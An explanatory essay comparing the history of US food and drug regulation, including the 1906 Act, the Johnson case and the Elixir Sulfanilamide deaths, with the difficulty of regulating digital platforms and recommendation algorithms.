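# Why rules for digital industries may be harder to establish than food and drug law was

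## The claim and the terms it uses

Congress built American consumer protection one industry at a time, usually after the industry had grown large. Federal agencies now oversee food, cars, household appliances and the sale of shares, and the strictest rules cover medicines. A company with a new drug must test it, then send the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Evaluating new drugs before sale is the best-known job of the agency's drug center, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process* page. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains that the company may not sell the drug without FDA approval.

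A new social media feature needs no such permission. A platform can release a new kind of video feed to all its American users overnight without having to show test results to any federal agency first. Platforms, such as Instagram, YouTube and Amazon, are online services that connect users with one another, with sellers or with content.

Natasha Singer, a New York Times reporter, contrasted product safety with digital privacy in The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Privacy Project* (2019). When Apple found that some MacBook laptops could overheat, the Consumer Product Safety Commission quickly issued a warning. The commission also announced a recall of about a million Fitbit wristbands after they gave people rashes. But no agency was responsible for issuing a warning when Apple learned that its FaceTime app let callers listen in on people who had not picked up. Nor was there an agency to recall a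 map published by the fitness app Strava that exposed the whereabouts of personnel on remote military bases.

Platforms are still subject to law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle its charges that YouTube had violated the federal children's privacy law. But the FTC also polices cereal advertising and funeral prices. Its chairman told Congress that year that about 40 of its employees worked on privacy and security, compared with about 500 employees at Britain's data protection agency.

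### The argument

One reading of this gap is that platforms are simply next in line. Singer tells American regulatory history as a series of giant industries that abused their power until Congress created an agency for each: railroads in the 1880s, cars in the 1960s, consumer lending after the financial crisis. The pessimistic reply is that the line has stopped moving, for reasons peculiar to digital industries. Set out in steps, it runs:

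1. Rules for food, drugs and consumer products came late, when those industries were already large, and legislators established them anyway.
2. They managed it because certain conditions held. Some producers wanted rules, people could trace harm to a product, products were stable enough for a statute to define, and the law left legislators room to act.
3. These conditions are weaker for digital industries.
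4. So late rules will be harder to establish for digital industries than they were for food and drugs.

For the condition about producers, the economist Marc Law's *History of Food and Drug Regulation in the United States* (2004) gives two examples of businesses that wanted their competitors regulated. Dairy interests wanted restrictions on margarine, and local butchers wanted meat inspection because the big Midwestern packers were taking their trade.

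The fullest account of traceable harm and stable products comes from a paper about a different industry. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether drug-style approval would suit the most capable AI models, and so has to list what drug approval assumes. Approval requires an identifiable thing to regulate, which in medicine is the molecule even more than the firm. It also requires harms that testers know how to look for. Many drugs put a heavy load on the liver, for instance, so researchers have developed a set of measurements for liver damage, and a regulator can assign probabilities to it.

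*Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, cites the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as a limit on regulators' legal room. American regulators cannot order a platform to take down derogatory posts, or videos that make teenagers ashamed of their bodies. The First Amendment gave makers of canned beef no similar defense against regulation of their product.

The argument is that rules for digital industries may be harder to establish because the conditions that accompanied food and drug law are weaker for them. This is an inference about causes, so it could be wrong even if all the history is right. Perhaps something other than those conditions got the old laws passed. Or perhaps legislators now have help that the food reformers lacked, such as a foreign statute to copy.

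The argument also leaves open whether anyone *should* regulate platforms more. Jane Bambauer, a law professor whom Singer interviewed, doubted that data privacy deserved its own agency. She could accept all four steps and be content with the conclusion.

### Harder to do what?

"Harder to establish" can mean that a rule is harder to enact, design well, or enforce, and in practice a rule can be harder in one of these ways but not the others.

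Patent medicines show how a law can be enacted decades before an industry comes under effective control. These were ready-made remedies that their makers sold straight to the public under brand names, often with extravagant promises of a cure. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered them, but in *U.S. v. Johnson* (1911) the Supreme Court ruled that claims about what a medicine could cure were essentially subjective and fell outside the law. Congress amended the law a year later, but the amendment required the government to prove that a seller meant to defraud, which made enforcement nearly hopeless. As Law recounts, the industry escaped effective federal control until new legislation in 1938.

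Digital rules can stall at any of the same points. Recent US legislation on children's online safety shows the difficulty of enacting them. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a package by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) that senators called essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill in August, which left the two chambers with differences to settle (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

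The European Union got past that stage in 2022 with its Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to document how they rank content and to offer at least one option that does not rely on behavioral profiling. The difficulty there is enforcement. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that early audits found limited implementation of the user-choice provisions and large gaps between the documented criteria and what outside researchers could observe.

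In the argument above, "harder" means that late rules for platforms are harder to establish than late rules for food and drugs were, not that acting late is harder than acting early in the same industry. The food and drug laws were themselves difficult to pass. Quarrels among interest groups delayed the federal law that passed in 1906, and the 1938 law took another long fight.

### Mature, and late since when

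Late regulation means rules that a legislature adopts after an industry already has a mass market, large firms and settled ways of doing business. An industry with all three is mature. We can check for them by asking whether a large part of the population buys or uses the product, whether a few firms have most of the trade, and whether sellers have converged on a way of making money that a new rule would force them to abandon. These conditions can develop at different times. For example, a service can have a hundred million users before its owners have worked out how to charge for it.

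An industry's maturity may help regulators by leaving them fewer companies to deal with, though it is usually seen as a disadvantage for them because large firms can afford to resist. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that drug approval works partly because the number of firms is manageable, and that approval may even depend on an industry with few large producers. They add that nobody has proved this.

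Lateness is harder to define, because it depends on the starting date and on which rule counts as the end point. The dates in Law's history show this. Massachusetts required official inspection of beef, pork and fish in 1641, so by one measure American food regulation is older than the country. Congress acted against adulterated imported medicines in 1848, passed its first general food and drug law in 1906, required proof of safety before the sale of new drugs in 1938, added proof of effectiveness in 1962, and set up premarket approval for medical devices in 1976. The 1938 safety requirement came 90 years after the import law and 32 years after the general law. Regulation was hardly late for margarine, which was new in the late nineteenth century and was subject to a federal tax and stamping requirements by 1886.

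The choice of starting date also changes the count for platforms. Congress has had some thirty years to create a regulator if the count starts with the commercial internet of the mid-1990s, or 22 if it starts with Facebook's launch in 2004. Neither date is wrong, but starting the drug count at the first patent medicine and the platform count at the first smartphone app fixes the result in advance. A fair comparison starts both counts at the same stage, such as the arrival of a mass market, and ends both at the same kind of rule.

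### Kinds of rule

Some rules only require sellers to give buyers information. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 requires packaged food to carry standardized nutritional information and serving sizes. A manufacturer may sell a very salty soup as long as the label lists its salt content.

A safety standard goes further and limits what the product may be. In the United States, monographs set the standards for many over-the-counter medicines. They list acceptable ingredients, doses, formulations and labeling, and the FDA likens them to a recipe book. A company that follows the monograph can sell its medicine without getting approval first.

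Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take it. Prescription drugs are the standard example. Combining required tests with the power to keep a product off the market changes how firms behave, though many rules do only one or the other. The regulator probably sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the cost comes from these tests, not from the agency's decision. And since drug companies earn most from their newest products, even a very profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval it will soon need again.

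Courts impose liability after harm has occurred. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and by YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended $3 million more in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers built the case on design features such as autoplay because Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, generally protects online services from suits over what their users post. Both companies had appealed by mid-July.

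Lawyers and economists call rules that apply before a sale ex ante, and rules or lawsuits that follow harm ex post. Most regulated industries are subject to both. The FDA approves a drug ex ante, and can still require a new warning or take the drug off the market years later. So the claim that rules will be harder to establish might be true of approval but false of liability.

### Lemons, tonics and feeds

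Economists usually explain a buyer's need for this help by information asymmetry, which means that the seller knows more about the quality of the product than the buyer does. The economist Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how much damage this can do. A lemon is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a car learns over time whether it is any good, but a buyer can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average car on offer gets worse.

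In his numerical example, quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* dollars to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But if the market price is *p*, somewhere between 0 and 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, and the average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, to a buyer. At a price of $1, for example, the average car is worth 75 cents to a buyer. If the price drops to 75 cents, owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth about 56 cents to a buyer. The same shortfall occurs at any price above zero, so no cars are sold.

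The market recovers if the sellers know as little as the buyers. The average car is then worth $1 to an owner and $1.50 to a buyer, so they can agree on a price in between. The harm comes from one side knowing more than the other, and part of it falls on honest sellers who go out of business.

Markets have their own remedies, such as the guarantees, brand names and professional licenses that Akerlof lists. A brand works because disappointed customers can shop elsewhere, which assumes that they can tell when quality is poor. Buyers can judge a search good by inspecting it before purchase, and an experience good after using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes and wine as the respective examples. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added that category in 1973. Their typical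 example was repairs, where the car runs again but the driver never learns whether it needed the new part.

Sellers do seem to take advantage of their customers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding that an ordinary person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. But in the paper's own model, competition can keep experts honest under a few conditions. One is that either the customer can verify what the expert did, for example by asking a mechanic for the replaced part, or the law makes the expert liable for doing too little.

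A patent medicine was a pure credence good, because buyers could not tell whether it worked even after taking it. Someone with a cough might drink a tonic for a week and get better, but most coughs clear up anyway, so a satisfied customer was no evidence either way. A member of Congress made the same point about adulterated food in a speech from the 1880s that Law quotes. He argued that a man who buys a paper-soled shoe will discover the fraud by wearing it, but that with many adulterated foods "scientific inspection is needed to detect the fraud", and ordinary consumers have no laboratory.

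A recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses and ranks what each user of a platform sees, is a more mixed case because users can easily judge part of its output. If Amazon recommends a kettle, the buyer will soon know whether it boils water. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) presents an economic model of a self-interested platform that knows more than its users. Consumers can check a recommendation perfectly, but checking takes attention, and more for some than for others. The platform gains from misleading people who would have accepted its advice anyway, but doing so may prompt warier ones to check. In the model, transparency has no single predictable effect on the recommendations because the effect depends on how consumers differ, which is a difficulty for labeling rules.

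*Agentic AI* cites audits that found Amazon's recommendations favored its own brands over comparable products from other sellers. Shoppers can't see how products are ranked, so someone may be happy with an Amazon-brand kettle and never learn that a better one was further down the page.

The effects of a feed are even harder for the person reading it to judge. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users of the social network X to either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. According to Nature Asia's summary, users who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more, shifted toward conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists, and switching the algorithm off did little to reverse such changes. The result may not apply to other platforms, but finding the effect took an experiment with a comparison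 group, much as it takes a trial to find out whether a tonic works.

Platforms can run such experiments whenever they like. In 2020 Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week, and those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by American school districts. The districts accuse Meta of then shutting the research down, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta's spokesman replied, according to Legal Reader, that the study was a pilot and ended because it had failed to rule out expectation effects, meaning that people who expect to feel better without Facebook will report that they do. He may be right about the study, but Facebook's users had not seen the result or the objection to it until the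 lawsuit made them public.

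## How the 1906 food and drug law was passed

Some producers asked for federal rules long before Congress passed them. In 1879 the editor of a trade paper persuaded a relative in the wholesale grocery business to fund a prize for the best draft of a national food law. An English food analyst won it by adapting Britain's law of 1875. A committee of the National Board of Trade reworked his draft, and a Connecticut congressman introduced it as a bill in 1881, according to the FDA's *The Long Struggle for the Law*. The food reformers had a foreign law to copy, as supporters of platform rules do now, but it still took them another 25 years to get a federal law passed.

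The historian Reier, in *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation*, cites a count of 190 measures to protect buyers of food and drugs that came before Congress between January 1879 and June 1906. Eight became law, and 141 went no further after being introduced. So few passed partly because the producers who wanted rules mostly wanted them to apply to others.

### New products and the trades they threatened

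Railroads and factories changed what Americans ate in the second half of the nineteenth century. Refrigerated rail cars allowed the big Midwestern packers to slaughter cattle centrally and ship the carcasses east, and by the 1880s their beef competed with local meat in New York and Boston. Margarine reached the American market in the early 1870s and sold well to working-class families because it was much cheaper than butter. A new baking powder made with alum undercut the traditional kind made with cream of tartar. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes how each of these products gave an older trade a reason to seek help from legislators.

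Dairy farmers gained the most. The federal law of 1886 taxed margarine by the pound and charged manufacturers $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48, which was a heavy fee for a grocer who wanted to stock a cheap spread.

Meanwhile, chemistry made it easier to cheat. A manufacturer could turn apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and grass seeds into "strawberry jam". North Dakota's food commissioner reported that he had never found a can of potted chicken in the state that contained a measurable amount of chicken. Shoppers bought more than ten times as much "Vermont maple syrup" each year as Vermont could produce.

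Public chemists could prove fraud in their laboratories, but rarely injury. Doctors and scientists who testified to Congress disagreed about whether preservatives such as borax were harmful, and Law and Libecap found little evidence that canned food or shipped beef had poisoned many people.

### State laws and their gaps

Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, but only about half of the laws put a particular agency in charge of enforcement. The others had little effect. State governments were small and had little money. Law and Libecap examined congressional testimony and other records from the time and did not find that corruption played a systematic part, though manufacturers seem to have applied pressure in some cases.

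Even a well-funded state had no power over a factory in another state. It could not stop the goods at the border either, because its food law did not apply to goods shipped in their original, unbroken package. Weldon Heyburn, the Idaho senator who managed the 1906 bill, told colleagues that some manufacturers obeyed the law at home by selling their fraudulent products only outside the state where they made them.

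Companies that sold nationally complained instead that the rules varied by state. A Chicago wholesaler told senators that "it requires a lawyer for each State to know what the requirements are", and a jam maker said he had to manufacture differently for each one. Such companies wanted a single federal law because it would cut their costs and might override stricter state laws (preemption). AI companies now make much the same request about state AI laws.

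Barkan (1985) argues in *Industry invites regulation* that by 1906 most industries were planning for a federal law, which they hoped would make their products competitive again in weak markets at home and abroad. Exporters had some reason for this hope, because Congress had started federal meat inspection in 1890 and 1891 to reassure European governments that had banned American pork. But an industry that wanted a federal law could still oppose every specific bill.

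### How rivals blocked the bills

Senator Paddock of Nebraska introduced a general pure food bill in 1890. Corn and hog farmers strongly supported it because a law against adulteration would hurt competitors who stretched lard with cheap cottonseed oil. Cotton growers sold that oil, so Southerners saw such measures as an attack on one of their crops. The Congressional Record for March 1890 lists a petition from the Chamber of Commerce in Mobile, Alabama, against a related proposal to tax lard that contained cottonseed oil.

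The Senate took no action on Paddock's bill in 1890 or 1891. It passed a weaker version in 1892, and then representatives of the cottonseed oil producers stopped the bill in the House.

Opponents also made a constitutional argument. The Omaha Daily Bee's *The Pure Food Bill* reported the debate that March, in which Senator Vest of Missouri accepted that Congress could regulate goods moving between states. But he denied that it could send a federal inspector into a shop to open packages that might never leave the state. He also objected to a clause against the meat of filthy animals, saying that he knew of no animal filthier than the hog and was very fond of eating it.

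The next deadlock was over baking powder. Cream of tartar manufacturers wanted wording that would put alum powders at a disadvantage, while alum manufacturers wanted a guarantee that nobody would use the law against them. By 1900 no wording could satisfy both groups.

Whiskey producers were divided over the legislation. Distillers of straight whiskey, mostly in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania, were losing customers to cheaper blends from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. They favored drafts that would require blends to list their ingredients on the label. The blenders objected that this would reveal their trade secrets, and their association organized against the bills. Porter McCumber, a North Dakota senator who supported the legislation, later reported that the blenders had boasted that they alone kept the Senate from acting in two successive Congresses.

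At three National Pure Food and Drug Congresses between 1898 and 1900, Harvey Wiley tried to get the trades to settle their differences before a bill reached the floor. Wiley was the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture and head of its Bureau of Chemistry, the small agency that later became the FDA. About 400 delegates attended the March 1898 congress, according to *For Pure Food*, a journal report from that year. Millers, brewers, candy makers and beekeepers agreed on a good deal, but the disputes over butter, baking powder and whiskey continued. Wiley took sides in the whiskey dispute. He detested blended whiskey and plotted with the distillers against the blenders.

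A bill that covered all food, drink and medicine affected producers in every congressional district. Its supporters had to hold these interests together through both chambers, while opponents only needed to delay it. Senate leaders seldom spoke against pure food. They agreed with the principle but objected to the drafting or gave priority to an appropriations bill. The House passed a general bill in each of the two Congresses between 1901 and 1905, the second time by 201 votes to 68. In early 1903 the Senate voted 32 to 28 against taking one up.

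In 1906 Senator Money of Mississippi offered a substitute bill drafted by the secretary of the National Food Manufacturers' Association and approved by 300 manufacturers. McCumber objected that it would interfere with state food laws, protect manufacturers too much and be very hard to enforce. The substitute also left out patent medicines.

### Patent medicines and the newspapers

Congress could have limited the law to drugs listed in two official handbooks, the United States Pharmacopoeia and the National Formulary, which would have left out patent medicines. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union wanted patent medicines covered because so many contained alcohol. The American Medical Association also wanted them covered, partly because they were dangerous and partly because people bought them instead of seeing a doctor. The manufacturers' trade group, the Proprietary Association, warned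 that a broader definition of drugs "would practically destroy the sale of proprietary remedies in the United States".

The manufacturers' best allies were newspapers. F. J. Cheney, the association's president, advertised in about 15,000 of them, and his contracts included a clause that voided the agreement if the newspaper's state prohibited the manufacture or sale of such medicines. Even small-town publishers therefore stood to lose money if their legislatures passed a ban.

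The amount of money involved is uncertain. Wiley estimated that patent medicine advertising brought newspapers and magazines $100 million a year. That is probably too high, because the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams put the public's total spending on the medicines at about $75 million, and manufacturers can hardly have spent more on advertising than they took in. Still, patent medicines were among newspapers' largest sources of advertising revenue.

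*Collier's*, a national weekly, exposed the contracts in November 1905. *The Patent Medicine Conspiracy Against Freedom of the Press* (Sullivan, 1905) begins with a debate in the Massachusetts legislature that March on a bill to require a list of contents on every bottle. Some twenty members spoke over a whole afternoon. One told of a young woman who had taken a patent medicine for a minor illness and was now in an institution for alcoholics. Sullivan pointed out that such an important and dramatic debate would ordinarily make big headlines.

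### What changed in 1905 and 1906

By then Wiley had spent two decades looking for ways to make people care about adulterated food. In 1902 he recruited a dozen young men from his department to eat controlled meals containing common preservatives, while his staff examined them and analyzed their waste. Newspapers called them the Poison Squad. Reier believed that the experiments proved the preservatives harmful. The medical testimony of the time does not support so strong a conclusion, but the experiments were excellent publicity.

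Women's organizations did much of the steady campaigning for the law. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, most of whose members could not vote in federal elections, set up a pure food committee in 1904. The committee wrote about 2,000 letters, sent circulars to every state, put on exhibits and petitioned both houses of Congress.

In the autumn of 1905 *Collier's* began a series by Adams on the contents of patent medicines. He reported that Liquozone, advertised for 37 kinds of disease, was nearly 99 percent water, with a little acid. Peruna was 28 percent alcohol, cost eight and a half cents to produce and sold for a dollar. Wiley's bureau gave chemical analyses to campaigners, and the American Medical Association's journal reprinted the articles for doctors, who then lobbied Congress. Wiley cared more about food than patent medicines, but according to American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley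 and His Poison Squad*, the fight over patent medicines brought his cause valuable allies.

Magazines could reach so many people because printing and postage had become cheaper and national brands paid for advertising space. An issue often cost less than ten cents. The growth of a national market had made food harder to judge, and it also helped pay for journalism about the problem.

President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for a food and drug law in December 1905. The Republican leader Nelson Aldrich usually worked against such bills in private, but this time he had to speak publicly, and he asked whether Congress should now prescribe what Americans ate and drank. The Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 4 on February 21, 1906.

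Any influence that *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meatpacking plants, had on the food and drug law was mostly in the House, where the bill had been waiting for months. Popular accounts often credit the novel for the law, but it came out as a book in the same month that the Senate voted on the bill, after running as a serial in a socialist paper. Albert Beveridge, the senator who wrote the meat inspection bill, read it in March, after that vote.

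Its effect on meat inspection is much clearer. Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed that conditions were filthy. The packers arranged for more than a thousand telegrams asking him not to publish the report, but he released part of it. When a packer testified that sales had fallen by more than half, the industry changed sides and supported federal inspection as the only way to win customers back. It insisted that taxpayers cover the cost and that cans carry no inspection date, and Congress conceded both points.

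Roosevelt also pressed the Speaker to bring the food and drug bill to a vote. The House passed it in June by 241 to 17, and Roosevelt signed both laws on June 30.

### Two votes in the Senate

Law and Libecap tried to measure what the journalism had changed by comparing the Senate's 1903 vote on whether to take up a very similar bill with its 1906 vote on passage. They found no other usable roll calls. For each vote, they estimated how each feature of a senator's state was related to the chance that he voted yes, holding constant the state's other features and the senator's party and ideology.

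If the articles in *Collier's* broke the deadlock, industries that opposed the law should have lost their influence on senators by 1906, and reform groups should have gained some. The share of yes votes rose from 0.32 to 0.71. In the results below, a positive number means that a yes vote was more likely, and the standard error in brackets shows how uncertain the estimate is. An estimate at least about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

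| Feature of the senator's state | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine production per person | −0.73 (0.31) | −0.20 (0.22) |
| Blended whiskey producers | −6.76 (0.43) | −0.26 (0.71) |
| Straight whiskey producers | 2.23 (0.62) | 1.94 (0.71) |
| Physicians per 1,000 people | 0.14 (0.39) | 0.63 (0.37) |
| Large food manufacturers | 0.24 (0.45) | 0.96 (0.76) |
| Temperance union dues per 1,000 people | 1.30 (0.95) | 3.87 (1.34) |

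The pattern fits the prediction. Patent medicines and blended whiskey reduced support for the bill in 1903 but had no clear effect in 1906. Temperance union dues, a proxy for organized reformers, had no clear effect in 1903 but a strong one in 1906. Straight whiskey increased support in both years.

Two roll calls are limited evidence, though, and these two are hard to compare because the first was a procedural vote and the second was on final passage. The yes shares also seem to count absent senators as not supporting the bill. Reier gives 63 votes in favor in 1906, 4 against and 22 senators not voting, and 63 out of all 89 is 0.71. Among senators who voted, the yes share rose from 28 of 60 to 63 of 67. So the 1906 results mostly separate senators who voted yes from senators who didn't vote. The four who voted no were all Southerners who objected on constitutional grounds.

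Some of the changes could also be due to chance. The temperance estimate rose by 2.57, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 if the two estimates are independent. The fall in the patent medicine effect is uncertain for the same reason. The change in the whiskey estimate is far larger, but it depends on the six senators from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio.

Finally, the articles in *Collier's* were one of several events between the votes, which also included the women's campaign and Roosevelt's message to Congress. Republicans were more likely to vote yes in 1906. Law and Libecap attribute this to the president's pressure on his party after *The Jungle* appeared, but the dates make that unlikely. Roosevelt's December message is a better explanation because it came before the Senate voted.

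### Whose law was it?

Historians and economists have explained the 1906 law in three ways. One is the public interest view, that Congress stepped in to help buyers who could not judge what they were eating. The home economist Ellen Richards wrote in 1885 that, compared with their grandmothers, Americans lived in "barbarous innocence" about everyday goods. The women's clubs and the strong temperance result in 1906 support this view. It does not explain why buyers needed regulators when they could sue, although people rarely sue over fraud they cannot detect, and many of the sellers were in another state.

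Others see the law as a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry uses regulation for its own ends. Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that large national food manufacturers wanted a federal law to disadvantage smaller local ones. In 1986 Donna Wood described producers who sought regulation to draw customers away from competing products. The Senate results fit Wood's account better. States that produced straight whiskey, an older product threatened by a cheaper one, favored the bill in both years. Whether a state had large food manufacturers made no clear difference in either vote, but this measure is crude because about half of the states had one.

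Producer support does not prove regulatory capture. As Law observes, an honest label helps both the company that sells real maple syrup and the person who wants to buy it.

Clayton Coppin and Jack High (1999) put Wiley at the center, portraying him as an entrepreneur inside the government who built alliances to secure his agency's future. Journalists had their own reason to help, because frightening stories sold magazines. Wiley did give material to Adams, and his bureau did get the job of enforcing the law. The Senate votes don't show whether the public was misled. If reformers gained influence after the *Collier's* articles, that may be because readers had learned about a real danger or because writers had alarmed them needlessly. Patent medicines were a real danger, since the alcohol and opiates in them were harmful to babies.

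Law and Libecap conclude that all three accounts are partly right and that hardly anyone got what they wanted. Wiley tried to enforce the law in favor of straight whiskey, but he soon left and his successors did not share his preferences. The bureau stayed small until the late 1930s.

Producers asked for a federal law in 1879, in the 1890s and in 1903, and each time the bill failed. Their support helped once the public was angry, but it had not been enough on its own. So when technology companies call for regulation, that doesn't mean a law is close.

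### What the law could not do

The 1906 Act prohibited interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs. Medicine labels had to state the amount of alcohol, opium, cocaine and certain other drugs, but manufacturers could still sell all of them. Nobody had to test a product before selling it. House and Senate negotiators removed a clause that would have let officials set food standards. The maximum fine for a first offense of shipping adulterated goods was $200, according to a medical journal's summary, *The Pure Food Bill* (1906).

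The law covered labels but not advertisements. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, gives the example of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt. After at least 13 unsuccessful appearances in court, its owner kept the package almost bare and used the radio to promise relief from arthritis, high blood pressure and kidney trouble.

In the law's first few years, officials had some success against false cures. They treated a false promise on a label as misbranding, and most manufacturers accepted this. President Taft reported in his *Message to the Congress Concerning the Pure Food and Drugs Act* (1911) that nearly 100 prosecutions had ended in guilty pleas and fines, and that many false cures had left the market.

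The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Johnson* (1911) ended this. The defendant sold "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" with labels that said it was guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act. The indictment alleged that the product was worthless and that he knew it. Justice Holmes, writing for the majority, assumed that the labels were in some sense false, but he read the law's ban on false statements as covering only false statements about what was in the bottle. He reasoned that the law's other examples of misbranding all concerned a product's identity, and that Congress had left misbranding to chemists, who could determine ingredients but were an odd choice to judge medical effects. He doubted that Congress had meant to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart".

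Three justices dissented. Justice Hughes pointed out that the Senate's version had covered only false statements about "constituent ingredients", and that Congress had then widened it to cover any false statement about the article itself. He agreed that doctors differ, but he thought that some claims were plain lies on any medical theory and that the law covered them. Three weeks after the ruling, Taft told Congress that the government would have to drop more than 150 pending cases.

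He asked for an amendment against knowingly false claims, and in August 1912 the U.S. Congress passed one, the Sherley Amendment. It extended misbranding to any statement about a medicine's curative effect that was "false and fraudulent". In *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court found the government's charge against a medicine sufficient because it alleged an intent to deceive as well as a false claim. A prosecutor therefore had to prove that a seller didn't believe his own claim, and a seller who sincerely believed that his tonic cured cancer could keep saying so on the bottle.

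## Disasters, statistics and proof of harm

Under the Sherley Amendment, the government prosecuted the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes, and lost. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took Banbar instead of insulin would die, and the death would look like any other death from diabetes. Cavers pointed out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that most worthless remedies were dangerous because they kept people from proper treatment.

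People usually couldn't trace the harm from medicines like Banbar to its source, although the argument about digital industries assumes that they could do so with older products. When people did trace harm to Elixir Sulfanilamide in the autumn of 1937, Congress responded with a stricter rule than reformers had put in any of their bills.

### Five years in committee

David Cavers, a law professor, helped draft the first of those bills in spring 1933. Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, had started the project, and most of the drafters were officials. They kept the FDA in its existing role of catching violations after they happened. Cavers thought that a licensing system, if feasible, would protect people better, but that Congress would not have accepted one. He also doubted that the science was ready.

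Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill that June and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it. The food, drug and cosmetics industries sold about $10 billion of goods a year and had businesses in every congressional district. Most newspapers ignored the bill, largely because they feared losing advertising revenue, Cavers thought. As far as he could find, the *New York Times* mentioned it on the front page once in five years, when there was a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

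The law barred FDA officials from spending public money to influence Congress, but they could put on an exhibition. Their "Chamber of Horrors" displayed Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy; an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman; and a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it. All of these were legal, according to *Part II*, the FDA's history of the 1938 law. Eleanor Roosevelt visited the exhibition, and Junod credits it and the book that followed with winning over many women's groups.

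The bill's opponents worked on its details and rarely tried to kill it. Cavers believed they expected some law to pass and feared that an outright victory would alarm their customers. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabeled product in more than one place at a time unless it was imminently dangerous. Makers of patent medicines led that campaign, with the Vick Chemical Company especially active. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police even health-related advertising. It preferred to leave all advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, where several former congressmen had jobs. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it for the rest of the year.

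### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that could cure bacterial infections. Doctors gave it as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet chemical normally used as antifreeze. His mixture was 10 percent sulfanilamide, 72 percent diethylene glycol and 16 percent water, with raspberry flavoring (Akst, 2013, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

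Massengill's laboratory checked how the product looked, tasted and smelled, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and no law required them to. The company sent out 633 shipments. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

The first shipments left in early September. On October 11, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying after taking an unfamiliar sulfanilamide compound. The association's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and it issued warnings through newspapers and radio. On October 14, a New York doctor alerted the FDA, whose inspector confirmed that eight children and one adult had died. Victims stopped passing urine and were in severe pain for one to three weeks.

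Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the rest. They read thousands of sales slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom gave up his list only after Texas authorities jailed him. Some prescriptions identified the patient only by a description such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old." In South Carolina an inspector found a bottle on a grave, where the dead man's family had left his medicines, as was the custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had distributed.

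Those six gallons killed more than 100 people, 71 adults and 34 children by Akst's count. Cavers, writing soon afterward, reported at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90. Other accounts give 107 deaths and describe most of the victims as children, which doesn't fit Akst's breakdown.

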